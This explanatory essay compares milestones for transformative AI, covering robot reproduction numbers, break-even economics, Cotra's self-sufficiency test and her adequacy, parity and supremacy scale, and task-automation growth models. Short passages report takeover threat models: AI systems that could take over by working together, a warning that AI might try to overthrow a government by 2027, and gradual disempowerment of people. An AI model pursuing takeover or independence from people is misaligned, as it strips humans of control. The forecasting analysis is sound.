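The simplest version of the physical account has one kind of machine that does all the work of making more of its kind. Suppose each machine makes *b* new ones a year on average, and a fraction *d* of the stock wears out each year. If *N* is the number of machines, then

d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *d*)*N*

When *b* is larger than *d*, the stock doubles every ln 2 / (*b* − *d*) years. A machine lasts 1/*d* years on average, so it makes *b*/*d* replacements over its life. The stock grows if this ratio, called the *reproduction number*, is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Epidemiologists use a similar number for how many people one infected person infects.

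| Machine (invented examples) | New machines each makes per year | Average life | Reproduction number | Change in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but durable | 0.15 | 20 years | 3 | Doubles every 6.9 years |
| Faster but fragile | 0.9 | 1 year | 0.9 | Halves every 6.9 years |
| Very fast and very fragile | 3 | 6 months | 1.5 | Doubles every 8 months |

The slow machine in the table builds at a sixth of the pace of the one below it, yet its stock grows while the other's shrinks. This is the best case for Gerald's view. A machine's skill affects only how many others it makes, and a long life can make up for a lack of skill. But the reproduction number doesn't measure speed. The slow machine has the highest number of the three, but its stock grows at only a tenth of the rate of the very fast one.

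A reproduction number could also give early warning. Gerald compared the situation to January 2020, when few people had caught Covid but the outbreak's growth already showed what was coming. He argued that a growth rate pointing to billions of robots would be enough for the world to count as transformed by July 2033, even if those billions did not yet exist. But he overstated the case when he called the outcome a "mathematical certainty", because the mathematics guarantees growth only while the reproduction number stays above one. Covid's reproduction number rose and fell as people changed their behaviour, and whether people could stop machines from multiplying is a separate question.

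The number might also change simply because there are more machines. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, derived a threshold that allows for this. In the notation used here, robots multiply by their own efforts when

(*b*/*d*) × e^(*Ka*) > 1

where *a* is the number of humanoid robots in billions and *b* is the rate at which each makes new ones while robots are still rare. *K* describes the effect of numbers. It is positive if each robot becomes more productive as the stock grows, perhaps because bigger factories can specialise. It is negative if robots compete for scarce inputs. When *K* is zero, the left side is the ordinary reproduction number.

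If *b*/*d* is 0.9 and *K* is 0.1, a small population of robots dies out if people stop adding to it, but a population above about 1.05 billion keeps growing by itself. If *b*/*d* is 1.3 and *K* is −0.1, robots multiply at first and then level off at about 2.6 billion. An early measurement could therefore give a false alarm or false reassurance. Nobody has the data to estimate *K*.

Zaccone and colleagues also point out that robots could become numerous without reproducing. In their baseline scenario, factories organised by people produce a stock of one billion humanoids by 2050 and nearly four billion by 2100. A rising number of robots is therefore no evidence that the reproduction number exceeds one. Conversely, robot-run production could overtake production run by people while robots were still a small minority.

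The baseline would not be enough for robots to equal people in number by 2100. If robots last ten years, start making other robots in 2050 and have a *K* of zero, each would have to add about 0.13 new robots a year, or 1.3 over its life, on top of what ordinary factories make. When the researchers varied their assumptions widely, the median requirement rose to about 2.1 over a robot's life. These figures rest partly on a market projection by Morgan Stanley, so the dates deserve little confidence. The threshold is much more secure, mainly because a population, by definition, grows when it gains more members than it loses.

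### What a $30,000 robot can earn, and what it can build

Nobody can yet count a robot's descendants, but anyone can calculate what it might earn. Take a robot that costs $30,000 and does work for which an employer would pay a person $30 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours. If the robot worked through all of them as productively as a person, it would do about $263,000 worth of work and repay its price in six weeks. At 10% of human productivity it would earn about $26,300 a year and repay its price in 14 months. If it lasted five years, it would break even at about 2.3% of human productivity:

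$30,000 / (5 × $262,800) ≈ 0.023

On these figures, a machine less than one-fortieth as productive as a person could still pay for itself, because it is cheap and runs around the clock.

The calculation leaves out computing power, electricity and repairs, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include in a similar example. Their robot costs $100,000 and replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. Because it can run almost around the clock without holidays, they assume it works as many hours as five people, whose wages would total $250,000 a year. They subtract $25,000 for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation, and conclude that the robot pays for itself in less than six months.

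Their robot works as well as a person. If it were only 10% as productive, it would earn $25,000 a year, just enough to cover its running costs, so it would never repay its purchase price. The same running costs would raise the cheaper robot's break-even point from 2.3% of human productivity to about 12%. This counts a little of the wear twice, since their $25,000 includes some depreciation. Gerald's claim still holds, because a robot 12% as productive as a person is still very clumsy. But the margin for error is much smaller than it looks from the purchase price alone, and it depends mostly on what the robot costs to run.

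Prices would change as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such high returns to draw in outside money until the market is saturated and robots compete with one another for work. The $30,000 robot needs to earn $31,000 a year to cover $25,000 in running costs and $6,000 set aside for a replacement. If it is as productive as a person, it can cover those costs until the price of work that takes a person an hour falls to about $3.50. If it is 20% as productive, it starts to lose money when that price falls below about $18.

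A robot can earn back its price without being able to build more robots, or the reverse. Falling prices can reduce what a robot earns, but they don't make it any worse at building robots. They might even make the next robot cheaper, if robots did much of the work of making it. A different robot might earn back its price by washing dishes and be unable to make any of its own motors.

A robot may earn back its price without being able to make a replacement, even if robots can do every job in their own supply chain. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot lasts five years and its whole $30,000 price goes on wages, from mining to final assembly. If those workers earn $30 an hour, making a robot takes 1,000 hours of human labour. A robot at 10% of human productivity does the equivalent of 876 hours' work a year, so it could make about 4.4 others in its lifetime. But if the workers earn $5 an hour,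 the same price pays for 6,000 hours, and the robot could make only 0.7 of a replacement. Its owner would still get the money back in 14 months, ignoring running costs, by using it in place of people who earn $30 an hour. Much of the apparent net production would come from the difference in wages between two countries.

Estimates of how fast machines could build machines avoid this problem and give slower growth. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If three-quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods, the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years. That doubling time is at least five times their robot's payback period.

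In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The one-year estimate assumes abundant and very capable AI, so it doesn't show how fast Gerald's clumsy machines would multiply.

### Wheat fields and profitable apps

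"Machines that produce more than they use" is too easy a standard as it stands. A farmer who sows one sack of wheat may harvest thirty, and someone who spends $10,000 a year running a weather app may earn $100,000 from it, but nobody would call the wheat or the app transformative. Wheat did help to transform the world, but that took thousands of years and a great many farmers. A usable version of the standard would have to specify which activities to include, what to count, how large the system must become and how to treat the work that people still do.

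The choice of activities can change the result greatly. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 hours in the robot's supply chain go into final assembly. A robot with human skills that bought kits of parts could assemble 438 robots a year. If it also had to mine the ore, make the chips and build the motors, it could make about nine. A company that counted only assembly would report a reproduction number above 2,000 for a robot that lasts five years, even though its robots would depend on outside suppliers for nearly everything. Such a company would have low *self-supply*, the degree to which a system of machines makes its own inputs. Zaccone and colleagues warn that full industrial autonomy would require several linked production chains to close, including mining, energy, chips and logistics, and that a single high production rate doesn't show that they have.

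The unit matters because a system can produce more than it uses in one unit and less in another. A heated greenhouse can make a profit on tomatoes that contain less energy than the gas burned to grow them. A data centre can earn more than it costs without producing any chips. Gerald wanted machines to "collect more resources/build more of themselves than their cost", which combines at least two units. A claim about machines that multiply should be measured in physical quantities, and the measurement has to cover every essential input. A surplus of steel doesn't make up for a shortage of chips unless someone outside the system will trade one for the other.

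A successful business is transformative only if its gain persists through many doublings and each doubling is reasonably quick. The field and the app stop growing when they run out of land and new users. The world had about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so their number would have to double almost 20 times to match the human population. At the pace of the slow, durable machine, that would take more than 130 years.

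Driverless taxis show how hard this is to judge from outside. In 2023 Gerald argued that they were still below the threshold, because if they had earned more than they cost, Waymo would have raised as many billions as it needed and expanded into every city in the United States and Europe at once. Waymo has since expanded far more slowly than that, though Christiano guessed in 2026 that it had about a quarter of the San Francisco market. The taxis may still cost more than they earn, or they may be profitable but held back by permits and the supply of cars. Gerald inferred from the lack of rapid growth that there was no gain. If that inference is allowed, no slow-growing business can count against his claim that a gain produces rapid growth.

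The hardest part of this criterion is deciding how to treat human work. If people may supply whatever the machines can't, the existing economy already meets it. With the help of billions of workers, the world's factories have made new machines faster than old ones wear out for two centuries. To distinguish a self-multiplying industry from an ordinary one with good equipment, the criterion must limit how much human work each new machine may require, or at least require that the amount keeps falling. The strictest limit is zero, but Gerald explicitly rejected that, and a system that needed one hour of human work per robot might change the world nearly as much as one that needed none.

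A workable version would count, in physical units, everything that goes into making the machines, and allow only a small and falling amount of human work for each new machine. It would also require the growth to continue until the machines made up a large part of the world's industry. This version is much more demanding than Gerald's original wording. It also loses some of the simplicity that made the idea attractive, because a forecaster has to understand the whole supply chain to apply it.

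Even this version describes only one way AI could transform the world. Another participant in the discussion replied to Gerald that criticality seems sufficient for transformative AI but not necessary, so a forecaster who counts only scenarios with criticality will underestimate the chance of transformation. This seems right for the stricter version, because AI might discover a technology as important as the steam engine and leave people to build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they expect much of this to happen before robots can run industry by themselves.

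Gerald answered examples of this kind by suggesting that cheap simulated experts might "quench", as a nuclear reaction does when it loses too many neutrons. They would saturate the market for certain services, then fail to expand into others because they lacked objective feedback or faced legal barriers. That could easily happen to AI that matched only accountants and lawyers, but it is less plausible for simulations of *any* expert, since those would include the engineers who design robots and the managers who run factories. AI whose impact stopped early would also not have met Christiano's definition.

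## Requiring that AI could carry on without any people

Gerald allowed people to keep supplying whatever the machines couldn't make. Cotra, who now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has proposed a milestone that allows no human help. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) imagined that everyone on Earth suddenly died. AI is self-sufficient if the systems left behind could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely, starting with only the existing chips, factories, power stations and robots. "Indefinitely" means until they reached hard physical limits, on Earth or in space.

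### What the machines would have to keep going

According to the post, which appeared in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would have to direct robots to repair, and eventually replace, the power supply and the buildings that house the chips to avoid powering down. To multiply, they might at first fit more copies onto the same chips by streamlining their code or training smaller models to imitate them. Once they could fit no more, they would need more hardware. With today's technology, that means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers with lithography machines, and constructing more buildings and power stations.

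Continued growth would exhaust the easiest sources of energy and materials, so the systems would have to find others. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra expects all this to require science far beyond what people now know. She suggests that the hardware might become microscopic machines that use carbon, oxygen and other common elements to copy themselves within hours.

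The machines could be much clumsier than people and still meet this standard, as with the net-production criterion. Self-sufficiency is so demanding because they must manage every essential task, including the ones they are worst at.

Some gaps in what machines can do would matter much sooner than others. Suppose the robots could do everything except make chips, and 10% of the working chips failed each year. After five years 59% would still work (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so the AI systems would have years to learn the missing skill. But if they couldn't repair power lines, the first bad storm might shut them down for good. A list of the tasks that machines can't do is therefore more informative if it also gives how long they could go without each one.

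The word "indefinitely" is also a problem. People already have the skills to keep a chip industry going for twenty years, but lasting for centuries would take discoveries that nobody can yet describe. Cotra calls her definition a minimal threshold, but its second half is hardly minimal. A forecaster could avoid the problem by naming a period, such as fifty years.

### Why Cotra prefers it to AGI

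Cotra was writing during an argument about whether AGI already existed. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't find the dispute very interesting. She thought people had built something fairly general and fairly intelligent, and that the term "AGI" was vague enough to cover it.

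She thinks that phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" let people use the same words while picturing very different machines. Her own milestone, self-sufficient AI, makes the difference obvious. She thought it was more likely than not to arrive within ten years, and expected many people who say AGI is already here to find that crazy. Her definition is useful even to people who think her forecast is wrong, because it exposes this disagreement.

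She is professionally interested in whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it could keep going without people would also destroy itself. She considered a more direct milestone, the point at which AI systems could take over if they worked together, but found it harder to define because people disagree about what counts as a takeover.

Self-sufficiency is easier to picture than AGI but no easier to observe. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, and people still do odd jobs throughout the industry. Nobody would know how hard those last workers were to replace, or be able to test it by removing them all.

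### Buterin's test and the role of deployment

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed something similar. In a post on X, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he defined AGI as AI powerful enough to continue civilisation if everyone disappeared and it were running in a robot body. He admitted this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the intuitive difference between AGI and the AI people are used to, which always relies on human input.

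Buterin's thought experiment provides the robot, but Cotra's doesn't, so her milestone depends on how AI has been deployed as well as on what it can do. An AI that could operate and repair every power station in the world, but that power companies used only to write reports, could pass Buterin's test. It might fail Cotra's, because the grid could go down before the AI had built enough robots to maintain it, though she allows that the AI might find a creative way out.

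Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects that once AI can handle every step of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Her reasons are that the industry isn't heavily regulated, its managers like new technology, and earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work.

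Those reasons apply to AI laboratories and chip designers much better than to the rest of the supply chain. Grid operators and mining companies are regulated, and many are slow to replace equipment that works. Cotra answers that AI companies could take over the steps that other firms were slow to automate. Perhaps they could, but opening a mine takes longer than installing software. Forecasting her milestone therefore means estimating both when AI will be capable enough and how long industry will take to install it, and it would help to state the two estimates separately.

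### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is all or nothing, so it doesn't show how far an industry has come. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) offered a graded scale. Cotra had noticed that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can double or triple the number of years they predict it will take.

The scale compares what a sector produces with and without its people. In every major sector so far, removing the people would have cut output by 100%. Farmers have far better machines than they had a thousand years ago, but a combine harvester still can't harvest anything without someone to run it.

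Let *Y* be a sector's output when people and AI work together, *M* its output if all the people left, and *P* its output if all the AI disappeared. Cotra's three stages are then:

- **Adequacy**, when *M* > 0: machines alone produce something, however little.
- **Parity**, when *M* > *P*: losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy**, when *M* > *Y*: output would rise if the people left.

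Suppose a sector makes 100 units a year. It would make 40 without people and 20 without AI. Output would fall by 60 units without the people and by 80 without the AI, so the sector has reached parity. It hasn't reached supremacy, because the 40 units it would make without people are fewer than the 100 it makes now.

The two losses add up to 140 units, more than the sector makes. This happens because people and AI are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. If they worked independently, the losses would add up to exactly 100 units. In Cotra's more extreme farming example, giving up modern machinery would cut yields by well over 90%, but the machines aren't adequate because removing the people would cut yields by 100%.

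| Sector (invented figures, except farming) | Together | Without people | Without AI | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, counting all machinery as AI | 100 | 0 | Under 10 | None |
| Machines that limp along | 100 | 5 | 60 | Adequacy |
| The worked example | 100 | 40 | 20 | Parity |
| A sector that has become like chess | 100 | 110 | 20 | Supremacy |

Parity on this scale differs from the human-parity criterion. Cotra compares the contribution of all the AI in a sector with that of all its people, and she expects people to still be better at many important subtasks when AI first reaches parity. Millions of copies of a mediocre AI could together reach parity even if none of them matched a good employee. Conversely, one program that equalled the best engineer in a firm of a thousand would satisfy the human-parity criterion for that job, but losing it would barely affect the firm.

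A sector could also reach parity without any improvement in its AI. Suppose people could make 50 units without AI today, and AI could make 40 without people. If people forgot the old methods over the next ten years, until they could make only 20 units without AI, the sector would pass parity even though AI could still make only 40.

Chess illustrates supremacy. A person can draw against a chess program by letting an AI teammate choose every move, but the person contributes nothing and still uses resources such as food. Buterin defined superintelligence similarly, ChainCatcher reports, as the point when people in the loop no longer add to productivity, as in board games. Cotra's wording is slightly weaker because AI could meet it while some people were still useful. If 990 of a sector's thousand workers got in the way and ten were useful, output might rise if all thousand left, and rise further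 if the ten stayed.

### Six milestones for AI research and AI production

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, chip factories and the firms that equip them, power stations, and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes some progress with no researchers | Machines turn out some new AI hardware with no workers |
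| Parity | Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the researchers | Losing the AI would cut production more than losing the workers |
| Supremacy | Progress would speed up if the researchers left | Production would rise if the workers left |

In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached research adequacy, but she expected it to within a couple of years. She guessed that if AI agents replaced every researcher and engineer, they would get hopelessly stuck within weeks. She wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might eventually make a little progress. No company would test this, because none would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it.

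Under her earlier, stricter test, AI research would be fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She places this somewhat beyond parity, which is right if losing its AI would slow the company by more than 25%, as seems likely by then.

At research parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which Cotra thinks would soon lead to research supremacy. The resulting systems could learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, run mines and make semiconductors. According to the copy of the post that credits Planned Obsolescence, progress through the three production milestones would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

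Much of the difficulty is in this last step. Faster learning would shorten a robot's training, but people would still have to do most of the work of building robots at first. AI could therefore reach supremacy in AI research while still falling short of adequacy in production. Cotra also argues that production supremacy would imply supremacy in any physical contest whose result an alien could judge, from mining ore to terraforming a planet. The inference is strong for mining, because making chips requires it, but weaker for terraforming.

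### How independence differs from growth

Machines can multiply quickly without being able to survive without people. Suppose robots do 19 of the 20 tasks involved in making more robots, and people do the other one. Each robot makes 0.8 new ones a year and lasts five years on average, so its reproduction number is 4, and the stock doubles about every 14 months. If people vanished and no robot could learn the twentieth task, production would stop that day. Even if everything else kept working, the stock would halve every three and a half years.

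In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee expects firms to automate 95–99% of a job, hire a person to do the rest, and then expand the arrangement. An economy of such firms could meet the net-production criterion for decades without ever being self-sufficient.

Machines can also keep working without people but build too few replacements to last. If the robots could do all 20 tasks, but did some so badly that production fell to a tenth of its level when people left, they would have reached adequacy. But each robot would make only 0.08 robots a year, or 0.4 over its life, so the stock would halve about every six years.

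The two ideas fit into one inequality. Let *R* be the reproduction number while people are helping, and *s* the share of production that would survive without them, which is *M*/*Y* on Cotra's scale. If machines wear out no faster when people leave, the stock can grow alone only if

*s* × *R* > 1

With an *R* of 4, the machines can sustain themselves if more than a quarter of production survives. The 40% in the worked example would be enough, and the stock of machines would double about every six years. With an *R* of 2, the same 40% would be too little, and the number of machines would shrink. AI can therefore reach production parity without being self-sufficient, or become self-sufficient before reaching parity. The second would happen with an *R* of 4 if machines kept 40% of production when people left and people kept 60% when the AI disappeared.

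As with net production, the step that loses the largest share of its output limits the whole supply chain. If chip-making kept 40% of its output without people but quartz mining kept only 5%, quartz mining would limit production once stocks ran out.

### Can anyone test for self-maintenance?

One proposal does set numerical conditions. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks systems from level 0, for fixed scripts, to level 4, for full AGI, with superintelligence above that. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use. Ten scores, for abilities such as planning, memory and revising oneself, combine into a single index, and two further conditions concern independence:

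- *Maintenance closure*: the system keeps at least a set share of its original index for a set number of days while its environment changes, with no human patches. Level 2 requires 80% for seven days.
- *Expansion closure*: the system finds, installs and learns to use a new family of tools, and does significantly better on tasks that need them. The improvement must disappear when testers take the tools away.

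An evaluator could check both. The changes would include redesigned web pages and updated software libraries, and the evaluator would count the days and watch for human repairs. Removing the new tools is a good way to show that they caused the improvement. But Chojecki released no benchmark, and the scores in his illustration are synthetic, so nobody has yet shown that the test works in practice.

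The 80% rule would also let a system lose most of one ability. The index is a weighted geometric mean, in which most abilities carry a tenth of the total weight. If one of those abilities fell to 11% of its former level and the other nine scores held steady, the index would still be at 80% of its former level (0.11^0.1 ≈ 0.80). Losing that much of its ability to plan could be fatal for a system that has to survive by itself. Separate minimum scores for each level might catch the drop, but the maintenance condition alone would not.

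The more serious limitation is that these conditions test software upkeep, while other people supply the electricity, chips and spare parts during the seven days. The physical score is optional for software agents. A version for robots lasts 14 days and adds changes in lighting, friction and load, but even at level 4 a robot needs to recover by itself from only 90% of the faults in the test. Chojecki also proves that a level-3 system would become superintelligent in finite time under assumptions that include a steady flow of resources and continued success on both closure conditions. A self-sufficient system would have to secure both for itself.

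Engineers could in principle run a physical version of the test by sealing off an industrial site, stopping deliveries, and comparing what wears out with what the machines replace. The test wouldn't have to last for years if the site were large. A thousand pumps that each last five years produce about four failures a week, so an observer would soon see whether the robots could make new ones. But the site would have to contain a chip factory, its suppliers, and their suppliers. A short test also wouldn't show how the machines would cope with a disaster that comes once a century.

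### Arriving too late, and the weaker versions

The main objection to self-sufficiency as a threshold is that AI would reach it too late to guide policy. A government that waited for it would miss any economic transformation that still relied on some human work, and might also miss the danger. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warned that AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, when people will almost certainly still be running the chip industry.

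People could also lose influence gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served human interests because they needed people to take part, and that the pressure to serve those interests weakens as machines replace people. If they are right, people could lose much of their influence while the last few million workers were still indispensable, and the self-sufficiency test would not detect the loss.

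Cotra largely accepts the objection. In her conversation with Lee she called self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone", and she thinks weaker versions will probably be more useful for policy. One would measure how many people are needed to sustain a given population of AI systems, which she guesses is tens of millions today. Another would measure how skilled those people have to be. A thousand experienced chip engineers would be much harder to replace than a thousand people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed an AI's instructions.

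She would like someone to map how AI is made and run, recording what people and robots do at each step, and then to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. This would show progress years before AI could do without people entirely. It would also differ from human work per machine, the measure that suits net production. Suppose ten million people sustain one million robots, and later twenty million people sustain a hundred million. Human work per robot has fallen by a factor of fifty, so the machines multiply more easily, but they depend on twice as many people.

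The count needs a rule for whom to include. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, given the thousands of components involved. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably take over the long tail of physical jobs at about the same time, much as language models took on coding, conversation and essay-writing together. Her forecast describes how the count might fall but leaves open whom to include. For example, a complete count would include both the technicians who keep the power grid running and the farmers who grow their food.

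The number of people AI needs might not fall smoothly either. Cotra and Lee discussed the possibility that very capable AI, working through human laboratory staff, might develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology instead of steel and silicon. The map of today's chip factories would then show millions of indispensable people until shortly before the AI could do without them.

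## How far production can grow when people must still do part of the work

The nearly automated firms that Lee expects can expand only until they run out of people. The human-parity and net-production criteria first differ over how far that expansion can go, because it determines whether the nature of growth can change before machines do every task.

### Twenty times the output with 5% of the work left

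Suppose that production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame, and that people do all of them. Then machines become able to do 95% of the work, measured in hours, and there are always enough machines to do it. Everyone they displace moves to the remaining 5%. Those tasks now get 20 times as many hours as before, so output can grow 20-fold, or about 4.3 doublings. Adding more machines after that doesn't raise output, because every worker is already busy with the tasks that machines can't do.

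The tasks left to people are *bottleneck tasks*, which machines can't do and which limit total output. If people must do a share *h* of the work, output can grow by up to a factor of 1/*h*.

| Share of the work that people must do | Largest possible growth in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |

Even if AI never learned to do the last 5% of the work, production could still grow 20-fold before stalling, a change close to the scale of the industrial revolution. World output per person rose about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000, on Muehlhauser's figures. An economy growing at 30% a year would take a little over 11 years to grow 20-fold.

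The argument depends heavily on displaced workers being able to do the remaining tasks. If none could, the same few workers would work the same hours and output wouldn't grow. If one in five could, 24% of the workforce would be doing tasks that used to occupy 5%, and output could grow 4.8-fold. Training also takes time. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would double every year. At that rate, machines could reach the 20-fold ceiling in little more than four years, about as long as it takes to train an electrician.

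The ceiling also depends on people becoming no more productive at the work they still do. If an AI system advising electricians through an earpiece let each of them wire two houses in the time it used to take to wire one, the ceiling would rise to 40-fold.

### When machines can partly stand in for people

The assumption of fixed proportions is probably too strict. A builder who can't find enough electricians can order rooms that a factory has already wired. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, or how readily producers switch from one input to another as relative prices change. An elasticity of zero means the proportions are fixed, while an elasticity of one means that when an input's price falls, producers use proportionately more of it, so its share of their spending stays the same.

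A common formula with an elasticity of one is

*Y* = *K*^*s* × *L*^(1−*s*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (including robots and chips), *L* is labour, and *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose that labour and technology stay constant. The capital stock stops growing when the part of output that people save and invest only just replaces what wears out. Output per worker is then

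(savings rate / depreciation rate)^(*s*/(1−*s*))

With a savings rate of 20% and depreciation of 5% a year, the ratio of savings to depreciation is 4. Output per worker then settles at about 2.5 times what a worker produces with a single unit of capital if *s* is 0.4, and at 256 times if *s* is 0.8. If *s* is 0.95, the formula gives about 275 billion times, which no real economy could approach because it would run out of energy and materials first. Under the other assumption about substitution, the same 5% share for people limits growth to 20-fold.

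Even so, growth ends for any *s* below one. Each new machine has less human labour to work with than the last, so it adds less output, but it wears out just as fast. With *s* at 0.8:

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Reproduction number | Growth of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 15% a year |
| 32 | 16 | 2 | 5% a year |
| 1,024 | 256 | 1 | None |

The reproduction number here is the amount of new capital that each unit of capital pays for over its life. It falls from four to one even though no machine has become worse, so an early measurement could again give a false alarm. The number stays at four only when *s* reaches one and machines do all the work of production. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would then rise dramatically, even if people still did the research.

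### Weak links in the American economy

Many economists think the elasticity between tasks is well below one. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) suggests that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The idea comes from the economist William Baumol. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so as factories make other things cheaper, haircuts and similar services take up a larger share of spending.

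In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much production is limited when people must still do part of the work. Their model treats production as a long list of tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so even an infinite supply of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the others, which they call weak links.

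Jones and Tonetti had no ready-made figures on which tasks machines had taken over in the past, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and classify them, year by year, as done by people or by machines. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

Combined with official statistics on output, wages and capital, these figures imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine that costs the same, it gains only later, as the machine improves. If machines still did only the tasks they did in 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

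The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's work is their use of ChatGPT, which they call a heroic measurement. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation was twice the true pace, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They offer better evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour typically find values around 0.5, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because those studies also count the effect of automating new tasks. The share of American income paid to the owners of computers rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have grown.

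The elasticity determines how much an economy gains when machines do 95% of the tasks and their output is unlimited. The gains in the table are calculated with the Stanford model's formulas, starting from an economy where people did everything.

| Elasticity between tasks | Growth if displaced workers stay idle | Growth if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
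| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The difference between the last two columns also affects another result in the paper. Jones and Tonetti imagine AI with infinite productivity at all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what workers are paid for, or a third of GDP. Output would rise by only about 18%, but this calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, including the number of people in physical jobs. If the displaced half of the workforce took up physical work and were as good at it as those already there, the gain would be about 48%. If the economy also doubled its stock of other machines to match, output would more than double. The 18% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the immediate effect, but not of the effect over twenty years.

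Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let the economy adjust, and they let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, but growth would pass Cotra's 20–30% before then.

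In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep about 3% of them permanently. We would therefore learn very little in advance from growth statistics about whether machines will ever take over the last human tasks.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links. Yet Jones disagrees with the optimists mostly about the speed of the change rather than its size. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk, Jones (2026) predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His updated fast scenario has growth of 13% in 2040.

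### Explosive growth with 13% of tasks automated

In a rival model, growth would keep accelerating with far less automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues present the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, gives the threshold as 13% of the tasks that people now do, if AI takes over the same share in every sector, including research. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

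Automating 13% of workers' tasks would not by itself keep output per worker growing if technology stayed constant. Suppose that capital earns 40% of income and workers earn 60%. If machines take over 13% of the workers' tasks, *s* in the earlier formula rises from 0.4 to 0.478. With a ratio of 4, output per worker would then settle at about 3.6 instead of 2.5.

Research feedback changes this by making technology depend on output. A richer economy can buy more chips to run AI, and some of that AI does research that improves algorithms, chips and other technology, which makes the economy richer again. Suppose this process multiplies technology by 2^*r* whenever capital doubles. Output then grows in line with *K*^(*s*+*r*), and growth accelerates if *s* + *r* is above one. With *s* at 0.478, growth would accelerate with an *r* of just over 0.52, even if people still did 87% of their old tasks.

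These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and the actual model tracks several kinds of research separately. Automating a task in hardware research, for instance, moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating a task in producing final goods. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

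Davidson and colleagues describe the condition for explosive growth in terms very close to the net-production criterion. A dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output, counting the benefits of research. This condition is measured in money across the whole economy, and it does not require AI to match people in general.

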